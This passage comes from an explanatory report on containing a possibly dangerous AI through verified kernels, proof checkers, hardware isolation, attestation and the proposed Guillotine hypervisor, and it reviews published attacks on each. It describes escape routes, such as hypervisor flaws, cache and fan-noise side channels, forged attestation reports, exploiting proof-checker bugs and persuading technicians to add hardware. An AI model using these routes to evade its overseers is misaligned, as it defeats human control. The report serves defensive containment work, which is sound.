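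The checker also needs an exact statement of what it is checking. Anthropic published its lattice proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step. Martin reports that Lean confirmed the proofs of the formally stated results, but that only AI models had compared those statements with the papers. A superintelligence could give a flawless proof of a statement that doesn't mean what people think it means. Much of what people want from an AI, such as a summary of a document or advice about a decision, has no exact statement to prove.

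### How often the AI runs

Even a small chance of escape per run becomes large if the AI runs often enough. Turchin (2021), in *Catching Treacherous Turn*, therefore argues for using a powerful AI as rarely as possible. In his example, people ask it 1,000 questions, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophic error. The chance of no such error is 0.9999^1000, or about 90%. If the chance of escape is 0.1% per run, the chance of at least one escape in 1,000 runs is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. To keep the total below 1%, the chance per run would have to be no more than about 1 in 100,000.

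Turchin suggests asking the AI for things that make further questions unnecessary. For example, the AI could write a limited program that searches for new drugs, and the operators could run that program as often as they liked. This would reduce the number of times they needed to run the AI but make each answer more dangerous, because they would be running code that the AI wrote.

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, and they may not be. If the AI can remember earlier attempts, or leave notes for later ones, its chances improve with practice. But if the only uncertainty is whether the hypervisor has a flaw that the AI would find at once, nearly all the risk from the 1,000 runs is in the first. Restarting the AI from the same saved state each time makes it harder for the AI to learn from earlier attempts, but doesn't remove a flaw that is already there.

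Turchin's estimate for combined barriers depends even more on independence. He lists around 30 containment measures and supposes that each would fail 90% of the time. If the failures were independent, all 30 would fail together about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰). But one corrupted administrator or one firmware flaw could disable many measures at once, and a superintelligence would look for such weaknesses. Turchin doesn't expect his system to contain a superintelligence. He considers an AI far above human level too dangerous to run even once, and wants to use containment to stop less capable systems from becoming one.

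The operators can do this calculation reliably for the one-time tags. The probability that any of a trillion forgery attempts would succeed, with each made against a fresh tag, is at most 10⁻²⁶. They can't do the same for the hypervisor because nobody knows what number to use.

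## Flaws in the trust layer and proofs that it has none

A trust layer can use an unbreakable signature scheme and still fail because the program that checks the signatures mishandles an unusually long file name. Nearly all software has mistakes like this, and a trust layer can be relied on only if its code has none that the AI can find.

### Why ordinary software is not enough

Owners of old, widely used software could once assume that its remaining flaws were hard to find, because many skilled people had already looked. AI has weakened this assumption. According to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview, the model that broke HAWK, had found thousands of flaws across every major operating system and browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability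 Hidden for 23 Years* reports that another Anthropic model helped the researcher Nicholas Carlini find several flaws in the Linux kernel that an attacker could exploit over a network. Many cloud providers use KVM, a hypervisor that is part of the Linux kernel and runs with the kernel's privileges.

Using a flaw is usually harder than finding it, but AI has improved at this too. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6 almost never built a working attack by itself, while Mythos Preview turned a set of flaws in the Firefox browser into 181 working attacks. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview to find a way into a program overnight and had a complete attack the next morning.

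These are a developer's claims about its own product, but outsiders have checked some of them. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that by 22 May 2026, Mythos Preview had reported 23,019 possible flaws in 281 open-source projects. Outside security firms had reviewed 1,900 of these and confirmed 1,726, or about 91%. If only half of the rest are real, there are more than 10,000 further flaws. The projects had released only 97 fixes by that date.

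flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* disputes that the model is exceptional. All eight freely downloadable models in one company's test also detected a flaw that Anthropic had showcased, and one of them cost eleven cents per million tokens (roughly, word fragments). This may be a fair criticism of the marketing, but it makes ordinary software look worse, since attackers wouldn't even need the best model.

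The operators can run the same models on their own hypervisor and fix the flaws they find. This is well worth doing but, as Anderson argued about human testers, failing to find a flaw doesn't show that there is none. The operators need a proof to rule out flaws that nobody has found.

### What the seL4 proof covers

The best-known verified program of this kind is seL4, a microkernel, which is the core of an operating system reduced to a few functions, such as dividing up memory and passing messages between programs. Drivers and file systems run outside it with fewer privileges. seL4 can also act as a hypervisor and run a whole Linux system in a virtual machine. It has about 10,000 lines of C code, and in 2009 its developers completed a machine-checked proof that the code meets its specification. Anderson had asked for a checker small enough to prove correct in 1972. Writing the kernel took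 about two person-years. The proof took about 20 and was some 200,000 lines long.

The specification describes an abstract machine, made of simple mathematical objects, and states how each request may change it. For example, if a program sends a message and has the right to do so, the message goes into the receiver's buffer and the rest of memory stays the same. The C program does this with pointers and bytes. To connect the two, the developers defined a relation R(a, c), which holds when the C program's state c correctly represents the abstract state a. They then proved that

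if R(a, c) holds and the C code can move from c to c′, the specification allows a move from a to some a′ for which R(a′, c′) holds.

If the relation holds when the kernel starts, it therefore holds after any number of steps. No sequence of requests can make the C code do something the specification forbids, even a sequence that no human would think of trying.

This is one link in a longer chain. The seL4 project describes four, though not every version of the kernel has all of them:

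| Link | What the developers proved |
|---|---|
| Security to specification | Programs can't get round the access policy |
| Specification to C | The C code does only what the specification allows |
| C to machine code | The compiled kernel does what the C code says |
| Policy to starting state | The set-up program gives each component the rights its designers chose |

The access policy rests on capabilities. A capability combines a reference to something, such as a block of memory, with a set of rights over it, and a program can use only the things it holds capabilities for. On the example server, the AI's virtual machine would have a capability to read the input documents and another to send answers, but none for the network card. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an article by seL4's developers, reports proofs that, whatever a component does, it can't gain more authority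 than the policy gives it or change data that the policy doesn't allow it to change. A further proof, about secrecy, covers information passed through the kernel's own storage, but not through timing.

The link from C to machine code also helps against Thompson's compiler attack. An automatic tool compares the compiled kernel with its C source, so it would detect anything a corrupt compiler added. The operators still need a clean copy of that tool.

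### Where the proof stops

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the developers take for granted:

- About 340 lines of handwritten assembly code (on ARM processors) are correct.
- About 1,200 lines of startup code leave the kernel in the right initial state.
- The hardware matches its formal model, and nobody has tampered with it.
- No device writes directly to memory in a way that damages the kernel.
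- For the secrecy proof, the model includes every channel through which information can leak. The developers know that it doesn't.
- The logic is consistent, and the program that checked the proof did so correctly.

They consider the last assumption much safer than those about hardware and low-level code.

Experience supports these proofs. In more than 15 years of testing and use, nobody has found a case where the verified code departs from its specification. In that time, people found small defects in every kind of code or hardware behaviour that the proof assumes is correct, and in unverified versions of the kernel. There is similar evidence for CompCert, a C compiler with its own correctness proof. Researchers spent six years of processor time looking for errors in compilers. In CompCert's main translation stages, they found none of the errors they had found in every other compiler.

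A proof therefore seems to work where it applies, which leaves an attacker with the parts it doesn't cover, and those parts are important on an AI server. The seL4 project's examples of unverified versions with known defects include the multicore kernel and the extensions for running virtual machines on x64 processors, and a typical server needs both. The server's accelerators and network cards also read and write memory directly. A hardware unit called the IOMMU can restrict which memory each device reaches, but then the operators have to rely on the IOMMU and the code that configures it.

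### A red team on board a helicopter

Between 2013 and 2017, professional attackers tested seL4 in a setting much like containment. They did so under High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA. The programme included Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself. In 2013 a red team hired by DARPA to attack the aircraft gained enough control of the original version to crash it or send it anywhere.

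Boeing's engineers then rebuilt the software on the helicopter's mission computer, which communicates with the ground and directs the flight computer. Fisher writes in *Formal Methods at Scale* that they divided the software into two partitions on top of seL4, one for the security-critical code and one for the camera software, which ran on an ordinary Linux system.

The red team had six weeks to break in and failed, according to DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* (2025). DARPA then gave the team administrator rights in the camera partition. The team also had all the source code and documentation, and access to all the helicopter's external communications. This is degree 3 on the scale of control. The team couldn't break out of the partition or disrupt anything outside it. In February 2017 the programme repeated the test in flight with people on board, and added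 a virus on a USB stick. Some subsystems were compromised, but the helicopter flew safely.

DARPA writes that a mathematical guarantee kept the attackers in the partition. The kernel's developers say more cautiously that they had proofs about the kernel and parts of the set-up, but that the connection between these proofs and the security of the whole helicopter was still informal. Much of the critical code was written in Ivory, a programming language that prevents many common errors but doesn't guarantee that a program does the right thing.

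The proof doesn't depend on who is attacking, so if its assumptions are true, a superintelligence in the camera partition could not break the kernel's isolation either. But the exercise tested those assumptions only against human experts, and their failure over six weeks is weak evidence that a superintelligence would find nothing wrong with them.

The camera is also easier to contain than an AI adviser. It can send wrong data to the other partition, but the software there checks the data before using it, and the helicopter can fly without it. The staff who use the example server have no comparable check on the AI's advice.

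HACMS is more encouraging about cost. Peterson, Miller and Duettmann point out in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* that most techniques for secure systems, including capabilities, date from the 1960s and 1970s. They think the obstacle is the trillions of dollars' worth of software already running on insecure foundations. In HACMS, Boeing's engineers moved the old software unchanged into a virtual machine on seL4, split it into several parts, and rewrote only the critical ones. Operators could likewise leave the AI's Linux system as it is and rewrite only the trust layer beneath it.

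### Programs that come with a proof

An allow-list is too slow where an AI writes new programs all day. In 1997 the computer scientist George Necula described proof-carrying code, another way to admit programs from an untrusted source. The computer's owner publishes a safety rule, and whoever supplies a program attaches a proof that the program obeys it. Before running the program, the computer works out from the code what must be true for the program to obey the rule, and checks that the proof establishes it.

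For example, suppose an AI supplies a program that adds up a list of n numbers, stored as a[0] to a[n − 1]. The program starts with i = 0. As long as i < n, it adds a[i] to the total and increases i by 1. The owner's rule is that the program may read a[i] only if 0 ≤ i < n, because anything else is outside the list and might be another program's secret. The AI claims that 0 ≤ i at the start of every pass, and the computer asks for proofs of three statements:

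1. 0 ≤ 0, so the claim is true at the start of the first pass.
2. If 0 ≤ i and i < n, then 0 ≤ i < n, so the read is allowed.
3. If 0 ≤ i and i < n, then 0 ≤ i + 1, so the claim is still true on the next pass.

All three are easy to prove. If the AI changes the program's test from i < n to i ≤ n, the program can read one item too many. The second statement then becomes "if 0 ≤ i and i ≤ n, then 0 ≤ i < n", which is false when i = n. No valid proof of it exists, so the computer refuses to run the program.

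Unlike a matching hash, a valid proof shows something about what the program does, and the owner needn't trust or even know its author.

### "Provably impossible"

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose basing all of AI safety on this idea. They argue that however intelligent an AI becomes, it can't prove something false or do what is provably impossible. Proofs are hard to find but easy to check, so people can let an untrusted AI find them. They would let AI write the code and the proof, but never the proof checker. They also want chips that run code only if it comes with a proof of safety, and similar controls on laboratories, drones and DNA synthesis machines.

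The AI itself would have to meet this standard. Tegmark and Omohundro expect neural networks to be too messy to verify, so they would use them only to discover knowledge and methods, which AI tools would then translate into ordinary, provable code. Nobody has yet done this for a large language model. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that an AI might need to be about as capable as a human to translate its own knowledge, and that this ability could come too late. They suggest that a second AI could study the first one's network instead.

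They also argue that nothing less than proof is enough. A computer has a finite number of states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently powerful AI may well find that way. But a violation can exist that the AI has no practical way to find. For example, an intruder could guess a server's 256-bit key, so nobody can prove that the server will never let an intruder in. The previous section's figures show that the lack of proof matters little in practice here, unless someone finds a better method than guessing.

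A trust layer needs much less than Tegmark and Omohundro propose. The AI can remain a neural network that nobody understands, as long as the operators can prove that the partition around it holds.

### A proof is about a model of the world

The best-known criticism, Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), argues that mathematical proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers used formal tools to check software on the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. The checks guaranteed that the code was free of certain design errors, but not that the lander would land or that none of its transistors was defective. To prove something about the physical world, they would have needed an accurate model of it and detailed data about its starting state.

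Dickson's point applies even to simple programs. Binary search finds an item in a sorted list by repeatedly looking at the middle of the remaining part, at position (low + high)/2. A respected textbook included a proof that the method was correct, but in 2006 the programmer Joshua Bloch reported that the version he had written for Java's standard library had for about nine years contained a bug that could make it crash. The proof treated integers as unlimited, while Java's stop at 2,147,483,647. In a list of more than about a billion items, low + high could exceed this limit and come out negative.

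Dickson was also responding to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024). The paper proposes combining a world model that describes how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks the outputs against both. Zac Hatfield-Dodds was equally sceptical in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, where he compared what some of these proposals demand to a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He likes the idea of using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for other work on AI safety.

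*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that a model can be useful without being exact, as long as it is sound, meaning that whatever it rules out doesn't happen. For example, a model might state only that a machine's temperature stays below 50 degrees. If that is true, engineers can prove things from it without knowing the exact temperature. They can also compare the real system with the model while the system runs, and switch to a simpler, safer controller if the two diverge. Martinez Suñe adds that the approach doesn't promise a failure rate of zero, since the specification can set a limit on the probability of harm.

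These are good answers to the complaint that every model is imperfect, but they don't help when the model leaves something out. Yampolskiy gives the example of an AI that sends Morse code with the processor's fan. A model might allow the fan any speed from 0 to 5,000 revolutions per minute, which would be a sound description of the fan. But if the model doesn't include a microphone in the same room, a proof based on it can't rule out the message. A monitor of the fan's speed would raise no alarm either, because the speed never leaves the permitted range. The designers have to think of the microphone themselves, which is the difficulty Lampson described in 1973.

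Dickson's objection therefore matters less for the trust layer's own code than for the AI's effects on the world. Whether a component can ever get a capability for the network card is a property of the program, and seL4's developers have proved similar properties. Proving that an answer will not harm anyone who reads it would require a model of the reader.

### How much of the proof AI can write

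A proof like seL4's takes about 20 person-years for 10,000 lines of code, which few organisations can afford. Engineers also have to repair the proof whenever they change the program. AI may greatly reduce the work of both writing and repairing proofs. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a 2020 OpenAI system that proved 56.5% of a set of theorems from the Metamath library, and a 2022 Meta system that proved 82.6%.

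Proofs about operating systems have been harder for AI than textbook mathematics. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) shows that language models had difficulty proving a theorem from the seL4 project. Such proofs use many definitions specific to one project and require long series of commands to the proof assistant, the program used to write and check them.

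Most of the new tools combine a language model with older software. *IsabeLLM* (2026), for example, sends an unproved statement to the model and checks the reply with the proof assistant Isabelle. If a step fails, the automatic prover Sledgehammer tries to fill the gap, and any remaining errors go back to the model for another attempt. Hou (2026), in *Vibe Coding an LLM-powered Theorem Prover*, built a similar tool that proved some statements Sledgehammer could not. AI models wrote all the tool's code, but even GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro struggled to implement its more complicated repair procedures reliably.

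*PROMISE* (2026) tests models on 223 theorems from the seL4 project and counts a proof only if Isabelle can replay it from beginning to end, so a model gets no credit for something that merely looks like a proof. But the theorems come from a finished project, where people had already written the specification, chosen the definitions and divided the argument into manageable steps. Much of the difficulty of verifying a new kernel is in that work.

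None of these projects had AI design and verify a kernel from scratch. They also used models that are no longer the best available (*IsabeLLM* used versions of DeepSeek R1, which came out in January 2025), so their results probably understate what AI can do now. The operators could reasonably plan on AI doing most of the routine proving, with people still responsible for what it proves.

### Accepting a proof from an untrusted AI

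If an AI wrote both the trust layer and its proof, the operators would have to rely on the proof checker. A checker can be small enough for an engineer to read in an afternoon. Tegmark and Omohundro mention one for Metamath that has 300 lines of Python, runs in time proportional to the length of the proof, and can check proofs in nearly all of mathematics.

Checkers have had flaws, however. Developers of the proof assistant Coq have counted about one critical bug a year in its core, which can let someone "prove" a false statement. Mathematicians rarely run into such bugs by accident, but an AI that wanted to pass off a bad program would look for them. The trusted computing base also includes the interpreter and operating system that run the 300 lines of Python, and both are far larger than the checker itself.

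The operators can reduce this risk by requiring every proof to pass several small checkers, written by different people in different languages and running on different machines. The AI would then need one file that exploits a flaw in every checker, much as an attacker in Wheeler's test has to corrupt every compiler the defenders might use. Researchers have also verified some checkers, and the proof for one of these, Milawa, extends down to the machine code that runs it.

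The AI must also have no influence over what is being proved. If it could add an assumption, it could add one from which anything follows, and if it could redefine "authorised", it could prove that every access is authorised. People should therefore write the theorem, the definitions and the list of permitted assumptions, and keep them in files the AI can't change. The checker should accept only a proof of that exact theorem. Nobody has to read the proof, which removes one opportunity for the AI to influence the staff.

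With these precautions, an AI's proof is about as trustworthy as a human's, and the operators can use it without knowing anything about the AI's motives. Such proofs could be very useful for parsers, the code that reads files and messages from outside, which DARPA estimates are involved in about 80% of known software vulnerabilities. The example server's PDF converter contains a parser, and an AI could rewrite the converter and prove that no input makes it read or write outside its own memory.

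But that proof would not show that the converter copies the text faithfully, or that it doesn't hide a message in the spacing between words. The operators could add both requirements to the specification if they thought of them. seL4's developers still test their verified code, partly to find out whether the specification matches what they intended.

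## Leaks and faults in the hardware beneath the software

Even if the operators run the AI's virtual machine on a kernel as thoroughly verified as seL4, the proof assumes an ideal computer, where each instruction changes only what the manual says and memory keeps its contents until a program writes to it. Real processors and memory chips depart from this ideal, mostly because manufacturers made them faster and smaller. A correct program can therefore leak a secret or use altered data.

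### How a correct program can fail

Reading data from a processor's cache takes a few nanoseconds, while reading it from main memory takes closer to 100. Programs in different virtual machines often share a cache, so when one program loads data, it pushes out some of the other's. The other program can time its own reads and work out roughly which parts of memory the first has been using. If the first program's memory use depends on a secret key, the timing reveals something about the key. The kernel has enforced its access policy correctly, since neither program has read the other's memory, but the secrecy proof is wrong to assume that its model covers every leak.

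Spectre and Meltdown, which researchers disclosed in January 2018, exploit speculative execution. When a processor is waiting for the result of a test, it guesses the result and carries on, then discards the work if the guess was wrong. The program in the previous section reads a[i] only if i < n, and a proof shows that it never reads outside its list. But in a Spectre attack, while the processor waits for the result of i < n, it may guess yes and read whatever comes after the end of the list. It soon discards that item, so the program still gives the right total. Discarded steps are assumed to leave no trace, but these may already have changed the cache, and another program may be able to recover the item through timing.

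Meltdown, which mainly affected Intel processors, violated the more basic assumption that the processor blocks forbidden reads. On those chips, instructions run speculatively could use data from the operating system's memory before the processor enforced the rule against reading it. Changes to operating systems and later chips dealt with Meltdown. Spectre is harder to eliminate because nearly all fast processors rely on guessing.

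Rowhammer alters data instead of leaking it. Main memory stores each bit as a tiny electric charge, in rows of cells so close together that repeatedly reading one row can flip bits in its neighbours. In 2014, Yoongu Kim and colleagues caused such errors in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested. A program may therefore be able to change memory it has no permission to write to. Every proof of a kernel's integrity assumes that memory keeps its contents, and Rowhammer breaks that assumption. If a bit flips in the kernel's record of who may use what, the kernel will enforce the altered permissions even if its code is correct. Servers usually have error-correcting memory, which repairs single flipped bits, but Cojocar and colleagues showed in 2019 that this makes the attack harder without ruling it out.

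Leaks do less damage to a trust layer that has no secrets, such as one that only checks the signed allow-list. But a program that handles the one-time tags or Freivalds's test does have secrets, so it shouldn't share a cache with the AI. Rowhammer is a threat even to a trust layer without secrets.

### What a secure enclave protects

The computer industry usually protects software from an untrustworthy operating system or hypervisor by running it in a secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment (TEE). As Sakurai explains in *TEE Anchor* (2026), the processor blocks all other software from accessing the enclave's memory and, in many designs, encrypts that memory. Newer versions, such as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, protect a whole virtual machine. The processor also signs attestation reports on the enclave and the machine's firmware, using a key that the manufacturer certifies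 as belonging to a genuine chip.

The operators of the example server could put the trust layer in an enclave. Then even an AI at degree 4, which controls the hypervisor, shouldn't be able to read or alter it. It's better to keep the AI itself outside, because an enclave would hide it from the operators too (although a lab may want one to stop people from stealing the weights). An enclave doesn't guarantee that the program inside will run. An AI that controls the hypervisor can deny the trust layer processor time, so the operators have to make sure that nothing important works without the trust layer's approval.

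The program in the enclave still shares caches with its host. Researchers claimed that a malicious host could infer sensitive data from protected virtual machines by observing caches and timing. Intel replied in *TDXRay* (2026) that software inside the enclave can prevent this by following Intel's guidelines. AMD, in its own *TDXRay*, called the techniques known and out of scope, and recommended constant-time code, which takes the same time and uses the same memory locations whatever the secret is. Writing such code is feasible for a short signature check but much harder for a whole operating system.

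### Forged attestation reports

Two attacks published in autumn 2025 showed that an attestation report can be worthless even if its signature is valid. Both used an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between the processor and its memory.

In the Battering RAM attack, researchers from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham gained access to protected memory on Intel and AMD servers using the older DDR4 memory. Their interposer cost less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) attacked newer DDR5 servers with second-hand equipment costing less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the price of such a setup at around $170,000. The attack also required control of the operating system. They extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine with a fully up-to-date security status, and could then sign reports for software running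 without any protection.

Sakurai traces both attacks largely to the way server processors encrypt memory. As long as the key stays the same, the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted result, so an observer who can't read the data can still recognise repetitions. An earlier Intel design for personal computers varied the result with every write. Intel gave this up partly to gain speed and to protect up to a terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it can't update the encryption on current processors.

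Chuang and colleagues also took an attestation report from an NVIDIA accelerator in a different computer and presented it as their own. They passed NVIDIA's confidential-computing checks while running their work, including a front end for a language model, outside any enclave. The accelerator's report was genuine, but because the processor's report was forged, nothing reliable tied the accelerator's report to the machine that presented it. A lab or regulator that checks remotely where a model is running could therefore be wrong about which machine it is on and how that machine is protected.

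Intel responded to Battering RAM by saying that its memory encryption isn't meant to stop such physical attacks, though an integrity mode on newer processors gives some extra protection against that one. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) kept this position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations, for the same reason. Neither company had promised protection against people with physical access, but many customers use enclaves because they don't want to trust whoever owns the machine.

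An AI can't install an interposer through software, so it would need a person to do it. KU Leuven gives data-centre maintenance staff as an example of people who could, and warns that the attack leaves no trace. However, the person may not need physical access to the AI's own server. If a verifier accepts reports from any genuine processor, a key taken from a single server in someone's home is enough to forge a report it will accept.

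As a defence, Sakurai proposes that an organisation sign a certificate for each of its processors, using the chip's unique identifier. The verifier then rejects reports from all other processors. This adds only about 5 milliseconds to each check, and Intel has a similar scheme for its own chips. A lab that checks its own servers would in effect be keeping an allow-list of machines. Sakurai assumes that attackers can't physically reach the machines on the list.

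Some attacks don't need physical access. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, forged attestation reports on AMD's first generation of SEV-SNP processors using only software. Their attacker controls the host and can replace its firmware, which is degree 4 on the scale of control. They extracted the secret from which the processor derives its attestation keys, so a forged report could claim any firmware version. Sakurai's certificates wouldn't help, because the stolen secret could belong to a processor on the list. AMD replied that no action was necessary because the attack depends on a flaw it had already disclosed. But that flaw is in code built into the chip, which AMD can't change after manufacture.

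Tom's Hardware describes another attack on AMD servers, Fabricked, that let a malicious host read and write protected memory and forge reports, also without physical access. AMD fixed it with firmware updates, listed in its *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration*. According to AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability*, the company has also released fixes for a flaw that could let a malicious hypervisor corrupt a protected virtual machine on the same processor core.

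Enclaves are still useful because without one, an AI that controls the hypervisor wouldn't need to find a flaw. But human researchers published all these attacks within about a year, so a superintelligence would probably find others.

### Guillotine

Enclaves try to keep trusted and untrusted programs apart while they share a processor. In *Guillotine*, Mickens, Radway and Netravali (2025) propose sharing as little as possible. They describe a hypervisor and the special hardware it would need to contain an AI that might be an existential threat, but they have not built a prototype.

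A Guillotine server has two sets of processor cores: hypervisor cores, which run only the hypervisor, and model cores, which run only the AI's code. Each set has its own caches and main memory, and no wire leads from the model cores to the hypervisor's memory. Model cores can't control hypervisor cores, but a hypervisor core can pause a model core, inspect and change its registers and memory, run it one instruction at a time, or turn it off. It can also clear the model core's caches and other internal state, in case the AI has hidden information there for itself.

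The hypervisor locks the model cores' memory settings so that the AI can't alter its machine code or create new executable pages (blocks of memory from which a processor may run code). This is meant to stop the AI from rewriting itself into something more capable. But, as with an allow-list, the AI can still write programs for any interpreter in the approved software.

Model cores can't operate any device directly, including the accelerators. They have to use ports, each of which is a capability for one particular device. For example, if the AI on the example server wants to save an answer, it goes through these steps:

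1. The AI writes its request in a small area of memory that both sets of cores can use, and sends a signal to a hypervisor core.
2. The hypervisor core examines the request and can log it. The hardware limits how often the AI can send signals, so the AI can't swamp the hypervisor with them.
3. If the request is reasonable, the hypervisor core writes the file itself.
4. It puts the result in the shared area and signals the AI.

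Before loading a model, administrators use a separate control console to check, by attestation, that the server has genuine Guillotine hardware and software. The hardware is in tamper-evident enclosures, and people regularly inspect it for tampering and for equipment that the AI might have persuaded a technician to add. On a network, the hypervisor's certificate shows other computers that they are dealing with a potentially dangerous AI. Guillotine hypervisors block connections to one another so that their AIs can't work together to improve themselves. Mickens and colleagues want the law to require the riskiest models to run on such systems.

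The server is always at one of six isolation levels:

1. **Standard:** the AI can use its ports under the normal rules.
2. **Probation:** the hypervisor restricts the ports or keeps more detailed logs.
3. **Severed:** the AI can't use any ports, but the model cores stay on so that the hypervisor can examine them.
4. **Offline:** all cores lose power, and switches physically disconnect the network and power cables. People can reconnect them later.
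5. **Decapitation:** the system damages the cables, so people have to replace them before the AI can run again.
6. **Immolation:** fire, flooding or an electromagnetic pulse destroys the machines and the equipment around them.

The hypervisor can move to a stricter level on its own, but moving to a looser one takes a vote of the administrators. The console and the hypervisor cores also exchange regular signals, and the server goes offline if these stop, so an AI that disabled the console would trigger its own disconnection. Once the cables are cut, an AI inside the server can't send data through them, however intelligent it is, but it may already have copied itself elsewhere.

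### What Guillotine removes and what it leaves

Mickens and colleagues claim that separate hardware eliminates many side channels by definition. The effect differs for each of the leaks and faults described so far:

| Leak or fault | Effect of the separation | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Cache timing | The AI and the hypervisor share no caches | Two AIs on one server may share caches, and so may programs on an accelerator |
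| Spectre and Meltdown | Model cores have no route to the hypervisor's memory, even speculatively | Leaks between programs on the model cores |
| Rowhammer | The AI can't disturb the hypervisor's memory if it is on separate modules | Bits may flip in the AI's own machine code, despite the lock |
| Timing of replies | None | The hypervisor may take longer over some requests than others |
| Heat, power and fan noise | Little, if the cores share a power supply and cooling | Signals to or from anything that can measure these |

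The hypervisor could hide its own timing by sending replies only at fixed intervals, which is a form of Lampson's masking. Every reply would then have to wait for the next interval.

The trusted computing base still contains the software hypervisor, the special processors, the physical safeguards and a "misbehaviour detector", which decides when the AI has become dangerous. Mickens and colleagues want the hypervisor to be formally verified. Their design makes this easier, because the hypervisor doesn't divide processor time between virtual machines or emulate devices for them. But they treat the detector as a black box, even though it is part of the hypervisor's software. They suggest it could filter the AI's inputs and outputs, or examine the model's internal calculations and change or interrupt them.

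The detector has to exercise judgement, which a simple checker can't do reliably against a superintelligence. If the detector is itself a neural network, nobody knows how to prove that it works. It also has to read what the AI writes, and might mishandle it as the PDF converter might mishandle a document. If the detector misses something, the rest of Guillotine can work perfectly while the AI does harm through ports it is allowed to use.

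The operators could limit the damage from a compromised detector by running it in its own compartment, with permission only to read data and request a stricter level. It could still fail to request a stricter level, but it couldn't open a port or alter the hypervisor. The proof of the hypervisor also wouldn't have to cover the detector.

### How much now depends on the hardware

An ordinary hypervisor relies on the processor to enforce a table that bars the AI from the hypervisor's memory, whereas Guillotine has no connection between the AI and that memory. The absence of a connection is much easier to check in a chip's design than the combined behaviour of caches, speculative execution and permissions. But it is hard to check that a finished chip matches its design, as Wheeler pointed out. The proof of the software would show that the hypervisor handles requests correctly, but the separation,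 the lock on executable pages and the attestation would all depend on hardware that nobody has yet built.

Operators who don't want to wait for that hardware could put the AI on one ordinary computer and the port checks on another, with a single cable between them. They would attach all devices, including the network connection, to the second computer. The two computers would share no caches or memory, which would give much of the protection against leaks. However, the second computer couldn't pause the AI and inspect its memory, and nothing would stop the AI from creating new machine code. Accelerators would also be a problem because they normally need a much faster connection to the computer that uses them.

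Mickens and colleagues acknowledge that Guillotine makes a model more expensive to run, but they give no measurements. Some processor cores would only supervise. This may add little expense on an AI server, where the accelerators do most of the computation. Sharing hardware is a bigger problem for cloud providers, which rent parts of one machine to different customers. To prevent leaks between customers as well, a provider would have to give each one separate caches and memory, or a whole machine.

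The ports could slow the AI down considerably, because its requests to the accelerators have to go through them too. Data centres often give virtual machines direct access to devices for speed, but Guillotine forbids this. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the AI needs 20 milliseconds and 500 accelerator requests to produce each word. If the hypervisor adds 10 microseconds to each request, each word takes 5 milliseconds, or 25%, longer. If the software combines all 500 operations into one request, the delay falls to 0.05%. But the hypervisor then has to judge the whole sequence at once, and could miss the kind of composition attack that Thiergart and colleagues describe.

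## Checking what the AI does against fixed rules

Putting the port checks on a second computer also means the trust layer doesn't have to check which programs the AI runs, because the second computer only checks the requests that arrive over the cable. *Governable AI*, by Wang and colleagues, uses this arrangement. Its rule enforcement module, a small deterministic program on a separate machine, passes, corrects or refuses each of the AI's commands before anything acts on it.

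### One command and one change of rules

The main example is a self-driving car. The sensors, steering, motor and brakes are wired to a controller that runs the module. The AI runs on another machine and can reach the car only by sending commands to the module.

One rule sets a maximum steering angle that depends on the car's speed, and replaces any larger angle with the maximum. Wang and colleagues don't give the formula, but basic mechanics supplies one. If a car turns its front wheels by a small angle δ (in radians) at speed v, its sideways acceleration is about v²δ/L, where L is the distance between the axles. To keep this below 3 m/s², the limit has to be

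maximum δ = 3L/v²

If L is 2.7 metres and the car is travelling at 90 km/h, or 25 m/s, the limit is 0.013 radians, about 0.7 degrees. A dangerous command then goes through these steps:

1. The AI asks for 5 degrees, which would demand a sideways acceleration of twice gravity and make the car skid.
2. The controller gets the speed from the car's own sensors, which the AI can't alter.
3. The module calculates the limit and finds that 5 degrees exceeds it.
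4. The module sends 0.7 degrees to the steering.

At 18 km/h the limit is about 19 degrees, so the same command passes unchanged. The module can enforce the limit without determining whether the AI made a mistake or was trying to cause a crash.

Suppose the transport authority wants a stricter limit of 2 m/s² for winter. An official turns on a signing computer and plugs in a USB key whose chip holds the secret key. The computer is always offline and is kept switched off between uses. It hashes the new rules, and the chip signs the hash. Someone then copies the rules and the signature to the car. They can use any route, even one the AI controls, because the module hashes the rules again and checks the signature and version number before loading them. For important rules, the authority can require signatures from several officials.

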